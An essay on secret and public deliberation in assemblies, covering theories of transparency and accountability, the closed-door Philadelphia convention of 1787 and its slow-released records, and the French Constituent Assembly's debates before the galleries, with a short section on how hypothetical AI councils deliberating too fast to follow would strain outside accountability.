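# Secret and public deliberation in assemblies, and what it implies for bodies too fast to observe

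## What an assembly can hide, from whom, and for how long

Any assembly that decides for other people has to settle who may listen. Many legislatures debate in front of galleries and cameras, while juries, cabinets and most high courts talk in private and then announce a result. Both practices have had defenders for centuries. Advocates of open debate argue that people cannot control officials they cannot observe, and advocates of closed debate reply that members who perform for an audience bargain badly and seldom change their minds. Many arrangements combine the two, such as debates that outsiders could not hear at the time but could read years later.

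These arrangements rest on a rarely stated assumption that an outsider in the gallery could follow what was going on. Suppose instead that a council finishes its whole debate before anyone outside can read the first page of it. The council hasn't locked its doors and will hand over the complete transcript. Can it still answer for what it decided? Some automated systems already act faster than any person can follow, and some people have proposed councils of AI systems that would argue and decide at such speeds. The answer depends on what outsiders must do to hold a council accountable, and when they must do it. Assemblies that work at human speed have left plenty of evidence about that.

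### The kinds of secrecy

A meeting can be secret in several ways. An assembly can conceal who attends, what they say, how each of them votes, which drafts they work from, what they decide, or why, and it can conceal any one of these while publishing the rest. A jury announces its verdict in open court without giving reasons. Appeal court judges confer in private but publish their reasons at length. Treaty negotiators sign in front of photographers but keep their drafts secret.

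An assembly can publish all its rules of debate without publishing any of its debates. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes transparency about events, meaning results, from transparency about process, and within process he separates procedures from operations. His example is a British university that puts its rules for marking examinations on its website but does not publish the mark each examiner gave a script or how the board settled their differences.

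An assembly can also hide the fact that it is hiding something. The legal scholar Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy*, calls this a deep secret, in which a small group of officials keeps outsiders from knowing that a secret exists. With a shallow secret, the public knows which item officials are withholding. People can demand the minutes of a meeting, and perhaps get them, only if they know that it took place.

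It matters just as much whom the assembly hides these things from. Ferejohn (2010), in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, distinguishes between keeping information from outsiders and keeping it from members as well. *Closed debate* is discussion that members can hear but outsiders cannot. Ferejohn's examples include the Philadelphia convention that drafted the US Constitution, ordinary juries, and the US Supreme Court, whose justices confer alone, although they take notes and some of those notes have later been published. A *secret vote* goes further, since even fellow members cannot tell who voted which way.

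Closed debate therefore leaves witnesses, unlike a secret vote. A member of a closed committee can keep a diary, talk to a journalist or testify before an inquiry, and her colleagues can contradict her. After a secret vote she can say how she voted, but no one can check, which is the purpose of the secrecy. Ferejohn believes that the main motive for secret voting is to prevent bribery and intimidation, because nobody pays for a vote he cannot observe. He finds this motive in Rome, which adopted the secret ballot for elections in 139 BC, and again in the late nineteenth century, when many people thought that political parties were buying votes. He finds more varied motives for closing a debate, which can let members compromise, keep out threats and bribes, and keep technical or dangerous matters from people who might misjudge them.

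A secret vote can leave a decision without a credible explanation. This happens in a kind of faculty meeting that Ferejohn has sat through more than once. Colleagues discuss a job candidate, and nearly everyone agrees that she is a leader in her field. Hardly anyone raises a serious objection, but she gets only a few votes in the secret ballot. Nobody has to explain the result, and no one can offer a credible reason for it or rebut one. The department can tell the candidate only that she did not get the job.

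Closed debate and secret voting can each exist without the other. Members of a closed committee commonly vote by a show of hands, while the Italian parliament, whose debates were public, took many of its votes by secret ballot until 1988. Secrets can also be kept from some outsiders and shared with others. The political theorist Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, discusses the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration negotiated with other Pacific countries. Officials reportedly showed draft texts to large companies and withheld them from labour representatives and the wider public. Bruno objects mainly to this unequal access. Selective secrecy is arguably worse than complete secrecy, because the few with access can shape the decision and the rest do not know that they should be worried.

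### How long the secret lasts

Many of these secrets have an end date. Heald borrows from company accounting a contrast between transparency in retrospect and transparency in real time. Under transparency in retrospect, a company trades for a year while outsiders see little. It then prepares its accounts during a reporting lag and discusses the results with stakeholders during what Heald calls an accountability window. The window closes and the managers go back to work until the next one. Under transparency in real time, the window never closes. Heald describes an intuition that a permanently open window disrupts the work more and tempts people to dress up what they show. He cites Britain, which stopped requiring listed companies to report every quarter after a government-commissioned review concluded that the practice encouraged short-termism.

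The scheme fits assemblies with one correction. A company usually has another year after a bad one, and the window opens in time to influence it. An assembly may decide a thing only once, so what matters is whether the window opens before the decision takes effect. The arrangements below are ordered from the earliest opening to none at all.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get, and when | Example |
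|---|---|---|
| Live visibility | They can follow the debate while they can still influence it | The French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated before public galleries |
| Ratification | They may hear none of the debate, but the proposal needs a separate public decision before it takes effect | The Philadelphia convention of 1787, whose draft went to the states for approval |
| Delayed disclosure | They can read a record of the debate after a fixed or open-ended wait, usually too late to change the result | The US Federal Reserve's policy committee, which publishes its transcripts after five years |
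| Permanent secrecy | They learn the result and never see the debate | The papal conclave, whose record stays sealed |

The delay before an assembly's records are disclosed can change. Heald points out that a new rule may apply only to future records or may also open old ones, and that people who spoke believing their words were confidential have more to fear from a retroactive rule. A promise of secrecy therefore reassures members only as far as they trust that nobody will later shorten it.

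Unlike the other arrangements, ratification adds a second decision, and a body can combine it with any degree of openness about the first. Ferejohn observes that legislatures almost everywhere confine secrecy to the committees and party caucuses that prepare proposals, and take the final vote in the open. He thinks the case for secrecy is much stronger at the proposal stage. But he concedes that whoever writes the proposal has a lot of power, and that people who can only accept or reject it sometimes have little control over what they get.

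The Pacific trade agreement illustrates the weakness. Under fast-track authority, Congress had committed itself to vote the agreement up or down, without amendments, within ninety days and after at most twenty hours of floor debate in each chamber. Bruno thinks this was probably enough time for the public to discuss the text. He is troubled that legislators made the commitment while the text was still hidden, when everyone involved knew there would be only one chance to get a deal and legislators could refuse only with serious consequences.

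Bruno uses cases like this to derive conditions under which he would accept closed deliberation. The public should ordinarily know who is taking part, the body should promptly publish its final decisions and completed proposals, and people should have a chance to debate major proposals before anyone adopts them. The conversation itself may stay confidential. These conditions seem reasonable, but "promptly" and "before" mean something only if the body and its public work at roughly the same pace.

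### Answering for a decision

Accountability requires more than openness, whether immediate or late. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it narrowly enough to test cases against. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must be obliged to inform a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, about its conduct and to explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish, and because forums sometimes reward. Consequences may include a fine, a resignation, a ruined reputation, or a veto that blocks or amends the actor's decision.

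Accountability in this sense comes after a decision. Consultation beforehand may be valuable, but Bovens classes it as participation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a short survey of the subject, also places accountability mainly after the fact. Both works add that officials who expect awkward questions later may act differently now, so an inquiry can influence decisions made years before it opens.

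Bovens insists that publication alone is not enough for accountability, because it does not by itself bring scrutiny by any particular forum. In an invented example, a town council of nine members meets in closed session and sells a disused library to a developer. Three months later it posts the complete minutes on its website, including the bids and speeches. Anyone can now read that the council turned down the highest offer. But the case has little on Bovens's list beyond an actor and some information, because the councillors have no duty to explain the decision to anybody, nobody has the standing to question them, and they face no consequences, whatever readers conclude.

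Suppose there is also an audit committee that can summon the nine, ask why they refused the best bid, and publish its findings before the next election. This is *accountability after the fact*, which means a body must explain a finished decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. It affects the councillors and may make the next council more careful, but it does not bring back the library, which the developer already owns. If the sale had needed a vote at a public meeting before it took effect, people could have asked the same questions in time to stop it.

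If the nine had voted by secret ballot, that would have done more damage than the closed doors did. The committee could call them all in, and each could claim to have opposed the sale. Many people contribute to what an organisation does, and outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He thinks it fairest to judge each official on his or her actual part, and a secret vote rules that out. The committee would have to censure the council as a body, blame the leader, or blame all nine alike. Bovens considers the last of these appropriate only in special circumstances, such as small bodies of equals. Any of the nine who had voted against the sale would be blamed for it anyway.

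The audit committee must also be able to do its job. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* warns that even parliaments with large formal powers can be "paper tigers" if they are unwilling or unable to monitor, and it lists time and expertise among the resources a forum needs. Heald calls transparency nominal when an organisation follows disclosure rules but its audience cannot make sense of what it discloses. Effective transparency requires an audience that can get, understand and use the information. Too much material can prevent this, just as too little can, and Heald notes that a government might overwhelm its readers on purpose.

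### Bodies too fast to follow

Speed can hide an assembly's deliberations even if no one intends it to. A *fast body* is a decision-making body whose members think and communicate many times faster than the people it governs. Its *speed-up factor* is the number of units of time its members experience for each unit that passes outside. With a factor of a thousand, they would get through a year of argument in about nine hours of outside time. The members might be AI systems or *emulated officials*, office-holders who are software copies of human minds. Such copies are hypothetical at present.

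A body too fast to observe could open its doors, stream its transcript live to the public, and satisfy the strictest open-meetings law. Yet a citizen who began reading at the opening word would still be on the first page when the members voted. In practice she would get delayed disclosure, with the delay being the time she needs to read. In Heald's terms, the transparency is nominal. The usual remedies for secrecy, such as opening the doors or publishing the minutes sooner, would not help her, because the body has concealed nothing.

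Better access to the machinery might not help much either. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on accountability for algorithms, disputes the common assumption that being able to see a computational system is enough to understand and govern it, and describes ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

A fast body can easily supply the information that Bovens's definition requires, because it can keep a perfect record and answer any question instantly and at any length. Speed causes far more difficulty for the forum, whose members must find the relevant passage, frame a question and weigh the reply at human pace. If the body keeps working in the meantime, it may make many more decisions before the first hearing opens, some of them based on the one under review. Its members can still face consequences afterwards, but too late to protect the people who live under those later decisions. A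 fast body could meet Bruno's requirement that the public debate major proposals before anyone adopts them, but only by waiting for its readers, which would sacrifice much of the speed that makes such a body desirable.

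## The Philadelphia convention of 1787, drafted in secret and ratified in public

In 1787 the American states were joined under the Articles of Confederation, a loose agreement in force since 1781. Their common congress could neither raise its own taxes nor enforce its own laws. Congress asked the states to send delegates to Philadelphia to revise the Articles, and every state except Rhode Island did so. The fifty-five delegates met from 25 May to 17 September, discarded the Articles and wrote a new constitution. Almost nobody outside the room knew what they were arguing about. The states then elected conventions to accept or reject the text. Records of the Philadelphia debates came out slowly, and the fullest was printed only after every delegate had died.

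### The rules of May 1787

On 28 May a committee proposed rules of procedure, one of which would have let any member demand that the minutes show how each member voted. Rufus King of Massachusetts objected, according to the Virginia delegate James Madison's notes, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Monday, May 28*. King argued that the convention's acts would not bind the public, so the public did not need this evidence, and that members would change their opinions so often that the minutes would fill with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia agreed. He added that a record of members' opinions would make it harder for them to change their minds "on conviction", and would give "handles to the adversaries" of the result if it ever became public. The convention dropped the rule without dissent.

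Mason's remark contains two motives for secrecy. One is that a member whose opinion is not on record can give it up for a better one, which should improve the decision. The other is that critics have no record to quote, which benefits the drafters whether or not they have decided well.

The convention adopted its secrecy rules on 29 May, after Pierce Butler of South Carolina had asked for protection against "licentious publications". According to Teaching American History's *Tuesday, May 29*, only members could inspect the journal, nobody could copy from it without permission while the convention was sitting, and members could not print, publish or communicate anything spoken in the house without permission. Another rule allowed members to reopen a question they had already settled, on the same day if everyone consented and otherwise after a day's notice. Together, these rules let members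 change their minds without newspapers reporting it. Gates's *Democracy in darkness*, a profile of the historian Katlyn Carter, reports that the delegates nailed windows shut and posted guards against eavesdroppers.

The delegates hid little from one another. Each state had one vote, which its delegation cast in front of the whole convention, and the rules called for a secret ballot only when members were choosing committees. The convention debated the constitution behind closed doors but did not vote on it in secret, so every delegate could later testify about the others.

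The convention also debated who should write its record. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina wanted a committee to supervise the minutes. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that the secretary was an impartial officer, while a committee might have "an interest and bias" in shaping the entries. Pinckney's motion lost, five states to four.

### How the vote on the Senate turned

The longest quarrel of the summer was over how to divide seats in the upper house of the new legislature. Each state had an equal vote under the Articles. Virginia, which had more than ten times as many people as Delaware, opened the convention with a plan to distribute the seats in both houses by population or by taxes paid. The states voted on this repeatedly.

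| Date | Proposal for the upper house | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | One vote for each state | Lost, five states to six |
| 11 June | Seats in proportion to population | Won, six states to five |
| 2 July | One vote for each state | Tied, five to five, with Georgia's delegation split |
| 16 July | One vote for each state, as part of a compromise that kept the lower house proportional | Won, five states to four, with Massachusetts split |

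Equal votes thus had the support of five states both in June, when the proposal lost, and in July, when it won. The political theorist Lynn Uzzell points out in Starting Points that the six states opposed in June were the three largest and the three southernmost. By 16 July North Carolina had switched to supporting equal votes, and the Massachusetts delegates were split two against two. New York, which had favoured equal votes, no longer voted because two of its three delegates, Robert Yates and John Lansing, had gone home. They believed that their instructions did not permit what the convention was doing.

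North Carolina's move fits the usual argument for closed doors. Its delegates agreed to give Delaware the same weight in the Senate as their own state, which had over six times as many people, and no newspapers at home reminded them of how they had voted in June. But there is little sign that they had been persuaded that equal votes were just. One of them, Hugh Williamson, had warned on 2 July that the convention would soon end unless both sides made concessions, which suggests he was afraid it would fail. The members who argued hardest about the principle did not yield. Madison spoke against equal votes to the end, and the defeat left him angry and frustrated, according to the historian Stuart Leibiger in *James Madison*, a Commonplace review of a book on Madison's notes.

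The convention changed its mind even more often about how to elect the president. In June it gave the choice to the national legislature. It switched to electors on 19 July, returned to the legislature on 24 July, and settled on electors again in September. If the delegates had had to defend each vote in public, they might have stuck to one method sooner, though not necessarily the best one.

Historians can date most of these reversals from the surviving record but can seldom explain them. The secretary, William Jackson, recorded motions and the states' votes but not speeches, and no one took down the debates word for word. In *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787*, the introduction to the standard edition of the records, Farrand (1911) found no question attached to about a tenth of the votes in Jackson's table. Historians also cannot compare the convention with an identical one held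 in public. Carter told the podcast Democracy Paradox that secrecy made compromise much easier, but she would not say that it led to a better or worse outcome. The closest parallel is the Paris assembly of 1789, which the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster has compared with Philadelphia, but the two differed in much besides secrecy.

### Madison's defence and Jefferson's objection

Madison defended the secrecy rule while it was in force. Teaching American History's *Secrecy Encourages Careful Deliberation*, an essay by the political scientist Joseph Postell, quotes Madison's letter to Thomas Jefferson. Madison wrote that secrecy would "secure unbiased discussion within doors" and prevent misunderstandings outside. He told James Monroe that it would spare the convention and the public many false and perhaps mischievous reports.

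Madison gave a fuller defence of secrecy more than forty years later, which the historian Jared Sparks recorded in his *Journal* for April 1830. Madison told him that opinions in the convention were at first so varied and crude that members needed a long debate to form any common system. If they had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt that consistency required them to keep their positions. Because the debates were secret, no man felt obliged to keep an opinion he had stopped believing. Madison thought the convention would never have adopted any constitution if its debates had been public.

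On 28 May 1787 Mason had already said much the same about recorded votes, which is some evidence that Madison did not improve his reasons in old age. Madison's report of the speech seems to be early. Farrand put angle brackets around what Madison added to his notes in later life, and in the scan of that page in Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, they open after Mason's speech, where Madison copied in the list of rules from the official journal.

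Jefferson disliked the secrecy rule. On 30 August 1787 he wrote to John Adams, the American minister in London, that the convention had begun with "so abominable a precedent as that of tying up the tongues of their members". He wrote that only the innocence of their intentions and their ignorance of the value of public discussion could excuse it (*Thomas Jefferson to John Adams*, Founders Online, National Archives). He also called the delegates "an assembly of demigods" and had no doubt that their other measures would be good and wise. He had no information to go on, since his latest news from America dated from 19 July and nothing had leaked by then.

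Jefferson trusted these men and did not expect a bad constitution, but he worried about the example they set. The next few years gave him some grounds for worry, because the new Senate also met behind closed doors at first. Madison moved towards Jefferson's position. In the 1790s he defended openness as a way to mobilise public opinion, according to *Democracy in Darkness* (2024), a review in the Journal of the American Revolution of Carter's book of that name.

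Carter treats the quarrel as part of a wider disagreement about what representatives are for, which the legal website Lawfare summarises in her terms as reflective versus insulated representation. On the reflective view, the people already have a will and their deputies should carry it into the chamber, so the people must be able to check that they do. On the insulated view, which she attributes to the men at Philadelphia, the common good does not exist until wise deputies work it out among themselves, and outside pressure spoils the work, so it makes sense to close the doors. Closed doors were also an old habit, though Carter notes that it was already weakening, since the House of Commons had let in reporters from 1771 and several state legislatures had opened their doors. The delegates knew this and still chose to meet in secret. She adds that they may have feared foreign spies, and that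 many of them had come intending to do more than revise the Articles, which was all they had authority to do.

The legal historian Michael Klarman treats that last motive as central. In Harvard Magazine's *Michael Klarman reinterprets the American founding* (2017), he describes the drafting as a coup by men who wanted a "nationalist and democracy-constraining" constitution and who first persuaded the other delegates to meet in secret. The article pairs this charge with Madison's remark about public debates. Madison and Klarman can both believe that meeting in public would have defeated the project, but they disagree about whether the public would have been wrong to defeat it. Neither can prove the belief they share, which rests on a participant's judgement and a plausible story about human vanity.

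### Delegates defend the text while the debates stay closed

On 15 September, as the convention was ending, Daniel Carroll of Maryland moved that it prepare an address to the people to accompany the constitution. According to Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, John Rutledge of South Carolina objected that this would cause delay and said that members could explain the reasons themselves. No address appeared, so the convention as a body gave no detailed account of its reasons, and individual members could give whatever account they chose.

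On the last day King suggested that the convention either destroy its journals or leave them with its president, George Washington, because he thought opponents of the constitution would make bad use of them. The members gave them to Washington to keep "subject to the order of Congress, if ever formed under the Constitution". Jackson then burned the loose papers. Only the new Congress could order the record opened, and it would exist only if the states ratified, so the people judging the text could not read the debates until they had approved it.

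The closing formula of the constitution also hid some disagreement. It said the states present had consented unanimously, wording that Gouverneur Morris had devised so that members who disliked the text could sign as witnesses to what the states had done. Mason, Edmund Randolph of Virginia and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts still refused to sign. Carter thinks secrecy gave the document a lasting air of unanimity, which would have been harder to sustain if people had known about the deals and quarrels behind it.

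Newspapers printed the full text within two days, and the old Congress sent it to the states at the end of September. The delegates now had to defend it clause by clause. Despite the secrecy rule, many of them described the debates and the convention's intentions in letters, newspaper essays and speeches, as Farrand shows. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention in December that he had recently spoken to a gentleman who had taken full notes in Philadelphia, but his listeners could not ask to see the notes.

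The most hostile account came from Luther Martin, the attorney general of Maryland, who had left the convention early in September. Maryland's legislature called on its delegates to report, and on 29 November Martin described at length the fight over the Senate and a faction that he claimed wanted to abolish the state governments. He complained that the rules had stopped members from consulting people at home or even copying the resolutions under debate. A Baltimore newspaper ran an expanded version in instalments that winter. The rules of 29 May show that he was broadly right about the copying, but his readers could not check his claims about his colleagues' motives and had to decide whether to trust him. Maryland ratified by 63 votes to 11.

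Other disputes stalled in the same way. An essayist who signed himself "A Landholder", probably the Connecticut delegate Oliver Ellsworth, accused Gerry of turning against the constitution because the convention had rejected a proposal that would have made him money. Gerry denied it and Martin backed him. In New York's ratifying convention, Lansing said that Alexander Hamilton had argued in Philadelphia for reducing the states almost to nothing, and Hamilton denied it. Yates, who had kept notes, supported Lansing. The state conventions could question some of these witnesses, but they had no neutral record to settle contradictions.

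Honest witnesses also misremembered. Sparks reports that Hamilton later denied having favoured a president for life, and cited a written plan he had given Madison, which he said limited the term to three years. Madison still had his copy, and it gave the president office during good behaviour, which in practice meant for life. Madison put the mistake down to memory, because a liar would not have cited a document that could refute him.

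### How far a vote on the whole text controls its authors

Under the Articles of Confederation, any change needed the consent of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures, so Rhode Island alone could have blocked it. The last article of the convention's draft instead provided that the constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine states had approved it. Virginia's plan had proposed from the start that the people should choose assemblies for this purpose. The drafters in effect set the rules for approving their own work. They made approval easier by lowering the threshold, and the process also became more public because the state conventions chose to meet in the open.

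Randolph wanted the state conventions to be able to propose amendments, which a second general convention would consider. Mason, who in May had argued for keeping members' votes out of the minutes, seconded him on 15 September. He said that the constitution had been made without the knowledge of the people, and that it was improper to tell them "take this or nothing". Charles Pinckney answered that conventions were serious things and ought not to be repeated, and every state voted against Randolph's motion. Carter reports that many Anti-Federalists, as opponents of the constitution became known, repeated Mason's complaint in the following months.

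A simple model shows how much control the public gets from a vote on the whole text. Suppose the powers of the national government are measured from 0 to 10, with the Articles at 1, and the voter whose support decides the ninth state wants 4 and prefers whatever is closer to it. Since 1 and 7 are equally far from 4, she will accept any proposal up to 7 rather than keep the Articles. Drafters who want 9 must come down to 7, but drafters who want 7 give up nothing, even though she would bring the text back towards 4 if she could amend it. The vote therefore sets an outer limit and leaves the drafters free within it. That limit moves outward as the existing arrangement gets worse, so if she had placed the Articles at 0, she would have accepted proposals up to 8.

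Madison's notes suggest the limit had some effect. He wanted the national legislature to be able to strike down state laws, but the convention rejected the idea on 17 July, after Gouverneur Morris said it would disgust all the states. Members also misjudged the public. When Mason asked for a bill of rights in September, saying it would reassure the people, no state supported him. Its absence became one of the strongest objections to the constitution. In February 1788 Massachusetts ratified by only 187 votes to 168, after the constitution's supporters agreed to recommend amendments with ratification. Other states also recommended amendments. The first Congress proposed amendments, and ten of them took effect in 1791.

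Voters who could only accept or reject the Constitution had extracted a promise of amendments, which the model does not allow. The promise was limited, though, since the ten amendments protected individual rights but left the Senate, the presidency and the federal power to tax as the convention had written them. AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution* argues that the familiar account, in which the bill of rights secured ratification, is partly right but overlooks much of the strategy by which supporters won unequivocal approval in eleven months.

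The order in which states voted also weakened the check. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia followed four days later. By the time New York's convention voted in July, keeping the Articles was no longer an option, and its members had to choose between joining a union of ten states and staying outside it. Opponents had held a majority of roughly two to one, but the convention ratified by 30 votes to 27. Melancton Smith, the opponents' ablest speaker, changed sides publicly after weeks of argument on the record. This counts against Madison's belief that people who commit themselves in public stop changing their minds, although the news from Virginia probably influenced Smith more than any speech. North Carolina and Rhode Island held out until 1789 and 1790, when refusing had become very difficult.

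The Philadelphia convention did rather well for a closed body by Bovens's definition of accountability. Its members produced the complete text, several of them faced questions in elected state conventions, and those conventions could impose the one consequence that mattered by refusing to ratify. The state conventions could not ask the body as a whole why it had decided as it had. They also could not hold each member to his own votes, because the Philadelphia convention had agreed on its second day of business not to record them.

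### The record comes out

The delay before disclosure had no fixed length and ended at different times for different people. Washington kept the journals for eight and a half years, then deposited them with the State Department in March 1796. Bilder, in *How Bad Were the Official Records of the Federal Convention?* (2012), connects the deposit with the first serious disputes over what the constitution meant. Less than two weeks later, Washington made the first official use of the journals, to support his side in a dispute with the House of Representatives. The House had demanded papers on a treaty with Britain, and he replied that, according to the journals, the convention had rejected a proposal to make treaties depend on a law.

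The other side also quoted selectively. In 1808, when Madison was running for president, Edmond Genet, a former French minister to the United States, published extracts from Yates's notes, arranged to make Madison look like an enemy of the state governments. In 1787 Mason had predicted this kind of use.

Congress ordered the printing of the official journal in 1818, and it appeared in 1819, thirty-two years after the convention. John Quincy Adams, who had to assemble it as secretary of state, found the papers so disordered that Jackson, the convention's secretary, could not explain them. *Letter from Jared Sparks to James Madison (1831)* describes the journal as "a very skeleton of dry bones", from which nobody could learn what any member had thought. The notes of Yates, who opposed the outcome, followed in 1821 but stop on 5 July 1787. Madison's notes, by far the longest, appeared in 1840,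 four years after his death and fifty-three years after the debates.

The disclosures came too late for anyone to hold a delegate to account, or for a voter in 1788 to learn whether Martin was telling the truth. They were useful to historians and lawyers, and they gave later generations evidence for their arguments.

### A record kept by a participant

Uzzell estimates that more than half of what is known about the debates comes from Madison, so the accuracy of his notes matters a great deal. Madison claimed in his preface that he had written them out during the session or within a few days of its close. Bilder, a legal historian, studied the manuscript's paper and watermarks and concluded otherwise. She told Holden (2016), in *Interview with Mary Sarah Bilder, 2016 James Bradford Biography Prize Winner*, that in the summer of 1787 Madison completed the notes only for the debates up to 21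 August. He wrote the rest in the autumn of 1789, from rough jottings and a private copy of the official journal. He kept revising for decades and replaced some of his own speeches. In BC Law Magazine's *Reframing the Constitutional Convention In Madison's Hand* (2015), she explains that he had since joined Jefferson's Republican party, and that the new speeches left out ideas the party opposed.

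Farrand had already found in 1911 that Madison revised his notes using other records. After the journal was published in 1819, Madison changed some of the votes he had recorded to match it. But the printed journal contained mistakes, and he copied several of them over entries that had probably been right. He also took more than fifty additions to speeches from Yates, whose notes he had condemned as very inaccurate. A vote that appears in both Madison's notes and the journal may therefore rest on the journal alone.

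Other scholars accept only part of Bilder's case. Leibiger agrees that Madison wrote up the convention's last weeks two years late, but he considers other claims speculative and thinks Madison mostly wanted to clarify his positions. Uzzell disputes Bilder's argument that Madison invented a speech against slavery, dated 6 June, and inserted it on a replacement sheet. She argues that the speech's absence from the other note-takers' records proves little, because their five sets of notes for that day total less than three-quarters of the length of Madison's. In *Madison's Hand*, a review named after Bilder's book, Rakove accepts that nobody can now ignore the problems Bilder identified, but he still regards the notes as the most important source for every history of the convention.

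The dispute matters less for the votes on the Senate in June and July. Madison was then writing his notes close to the events, and other delegates' notes give some check on them. Mason's protest on 15 September against telling the people to "take this or nothing" is in the part Madison wrote up in 1789. Its substance is believable, since Mason refused to sign and soon published his objections, but the exact words are less reliable. Madison's own speeches call for the most caution, because he had the strongest motive to revise them and the manuscript has replacement sheets there.

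He was not unusual in this. King reworked his notes many years later and changed their substance in a few places. Charles Pinckney sent Adams what he believed was the plan he had presented in May 1787, but it contained provisions that had emerged only from later debates. Madison thought Pinckney had added to his copy during the convention and then forgotten which parts were new.

The long delay before publication made such drift harder to correct. Bilder believes that Madison held his notes back partly because other delegates were still alive, some with notes of their own, and might have accused him of misrepresenting his own remarks. He outlived them all, so no delegate was left to contradict the notes when they appeared. Later generations came to rely on a record that one member had supervised alone for almost fifty years, although the convention had refused to let a committee of its members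 supervise the minutes for fear of bias.

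## The French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791, debating before the galleries

Two years after the Philadelphia delegates met in secret, a much larger assembly began writing a constitution for France and let the public watch. Because the crown was nearly bankrupt, Louis XVI had summoned the Estates General, a body of clergy, nobles and commoners that had not met since 1614. It opened at Versailles in May 1789. In June the commoners, known as the Third Estate, declared themselves a National Assembly, and the other two orders soon joined them. This Constituent Assembly passed ordinary laws while it drafted the constitution, which it completed in September 1791 and which lasted less than a year.

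### Galleries, newspapers and votes

Coniez (2010), in *The debate on public ballot in the French Parliament (XIXth century)*, describes galleries that could hold thousands of spectators, who shouted congratulations, insults and threats. Some witnesses found the spectators' silence even more daunting. Petitioners came into the hall to read out their demands, and newspapers reported the speeches. Outsiders could therefore follow the debates as they happened.

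How much the public knew about each deputy's vote depended on the voting method. From 30 May 1789 deputies voted by standing up or staying in their seats, which was quick but hard to count in so large a hall. The term "semi-public", from the title of Elster's *Semi-public Voting in the Constituante* (2015), fits this method well, because people in the room could see who stood but the vote produced no list of names. On 30 July the Assembly added a roll call for doubtful results and the most important decisions, in which each deputy answered yes or no aloud when called. According to Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), radical deputies insisted on roll calls, and the names of those who opposed radical measures then circulated in Paris. Coniez adds that lists of voters circulated throughout the country and that people sometimes harassed deputies' families.

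The deputies argued about this openness from the start. Jean-Joseph Mounier, the leader of the moderates, wanted them to do much of their work in small committees, which he thought encouraged cool reason and protected members from vanity and the fear of disapproval. Bouche, a deputy on the radical side, replied that committees weakened revolutionary fervour. He preferred large meetings, where people's spirits rose and names and ranks did not matter. He had a point about rank, since a village lawyer might well have deferred to a duke in a small committee. Elster (2005) recounts in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* that the Assembly agreed to hold full sessions in the morning and committees in the afternoon, but soon held only full sessions, which the moderates saw as the beginning of the end.

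### The votes on a second chamber and the royal veto

At the end of the summer the Assembly had to settle the structure of the new government. Mounier's group wanted a legislature of two chambers and an absolute royal veto, which would let the king block a law for good. Most of their opponents wanted a single chamber and a suspensive veto, which would only let him delay one. Many Parisians saw the absolute veto as a plan to undo the revolution. On 30 August a crowd left the Palais-Royal, a garden where political agitators gathered, to march on Versailles, but the National Guard turned it back. Supporters of the absolute veto received threatening letters. The Assembly then decided both questions by roll call.

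| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 1789 | One chamber or two | 849 for one, 89 for two, 122 abstaining |
| 11 September 1789 | Suspensive or absolute veto | 673 for suspensive, 325 for absolute, 11 abstaining |

Elster, following the French historian Jean Egret, argues that many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared reprisals, and that both defeats "owed much" to this fear. Such behaviour is called the *conformity effect*, in which members hide doubts or dissent because they expect to be judged.

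The figures allow a rough check on this claim. If frightened deputies voted with the majority, it would have taken 175 of them to decide the vote on the veto, about a quarter of those who supported the suspensive version. That is a large but believable number. It would have taken 381 to decide the vote on the second chamber, nearly half the majority, and still 320 if all 122 abstainers secretly favoured two chambers. The 325 deputies who supported the absolute veto aloud, although Parisians hated that measure more, were evidently not too frightened to vote against the crowd. So fear may have decided the vote on the veto, but the second chamber would probably have lost anyway.

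Other motives influenced both results. Many provincial nobles disliked the idea of an upper house because they expected the great court families to fill it. Jacques Necker, the king's chief minister, had let it be known that the king would settle for a suspensive veto, so a royalist could vote for one with a clear conscience.

The people in the galleries had also not elected most of the deputies. Elster notes that many deputies had arrived with instructions from their constituents to vote for an absolute veto, and the Assembly decided to ignore such instructions. Emmanuel Sieyès had argued that deputies could form a national will only by listening to one another and changing their minds, which they could not do if their voters had bound them in advance. But a deputy freed from his distant constituents still had to face the Parisians in the gallery, so debating before a live audience gave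 the most influence to people who lived near enough to attend.

### The moderates leave

On 5 October thousands of Parisian women marched to Versailles to demand bread, and the National Guard followed them. Some of the women pushed into the Assembly's hall and sat down among the deputies while Mounier was presiding. The next day the crowd forced the royal family to move to Paris. The Assembly followed later that month, which brought it closer to the crowds the moderates feared.

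Mounier went home to Dauphiné within days, resigned his seat in November, and left France in 1790. His ally Lally-Tollendal also gave up his seat, and other deputies applied for passports. Mounier and Lally-Tollendal published defences of their conduct, but by then they could no longer vote. Pierre-Victor Malouet, who shared most of their views, stayed and kept opposing the majority until 1791. Two New York delegates had also walked out of the Philadelphia convention, but over their instructions. The departures from Paris were partly an effect of publicity, and they weakened the moderate side in every vote that followed.

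### Arguing and bargaining

Elster's comparison of the two assemblies depends on a distinction between arguing and bargaining as ways of reaching agreement. People argue when they try to persuade one another with reasons, which listeners judge by whether they are true or fair. They bargain when they exchange threats and promises, which listeners judge by whether the speaker will carry them out. Elster thinks that an audience pushes speakers towards arguing, while privacy encourages bargaining because nobody needs to pretend that a proposal serves everyone.

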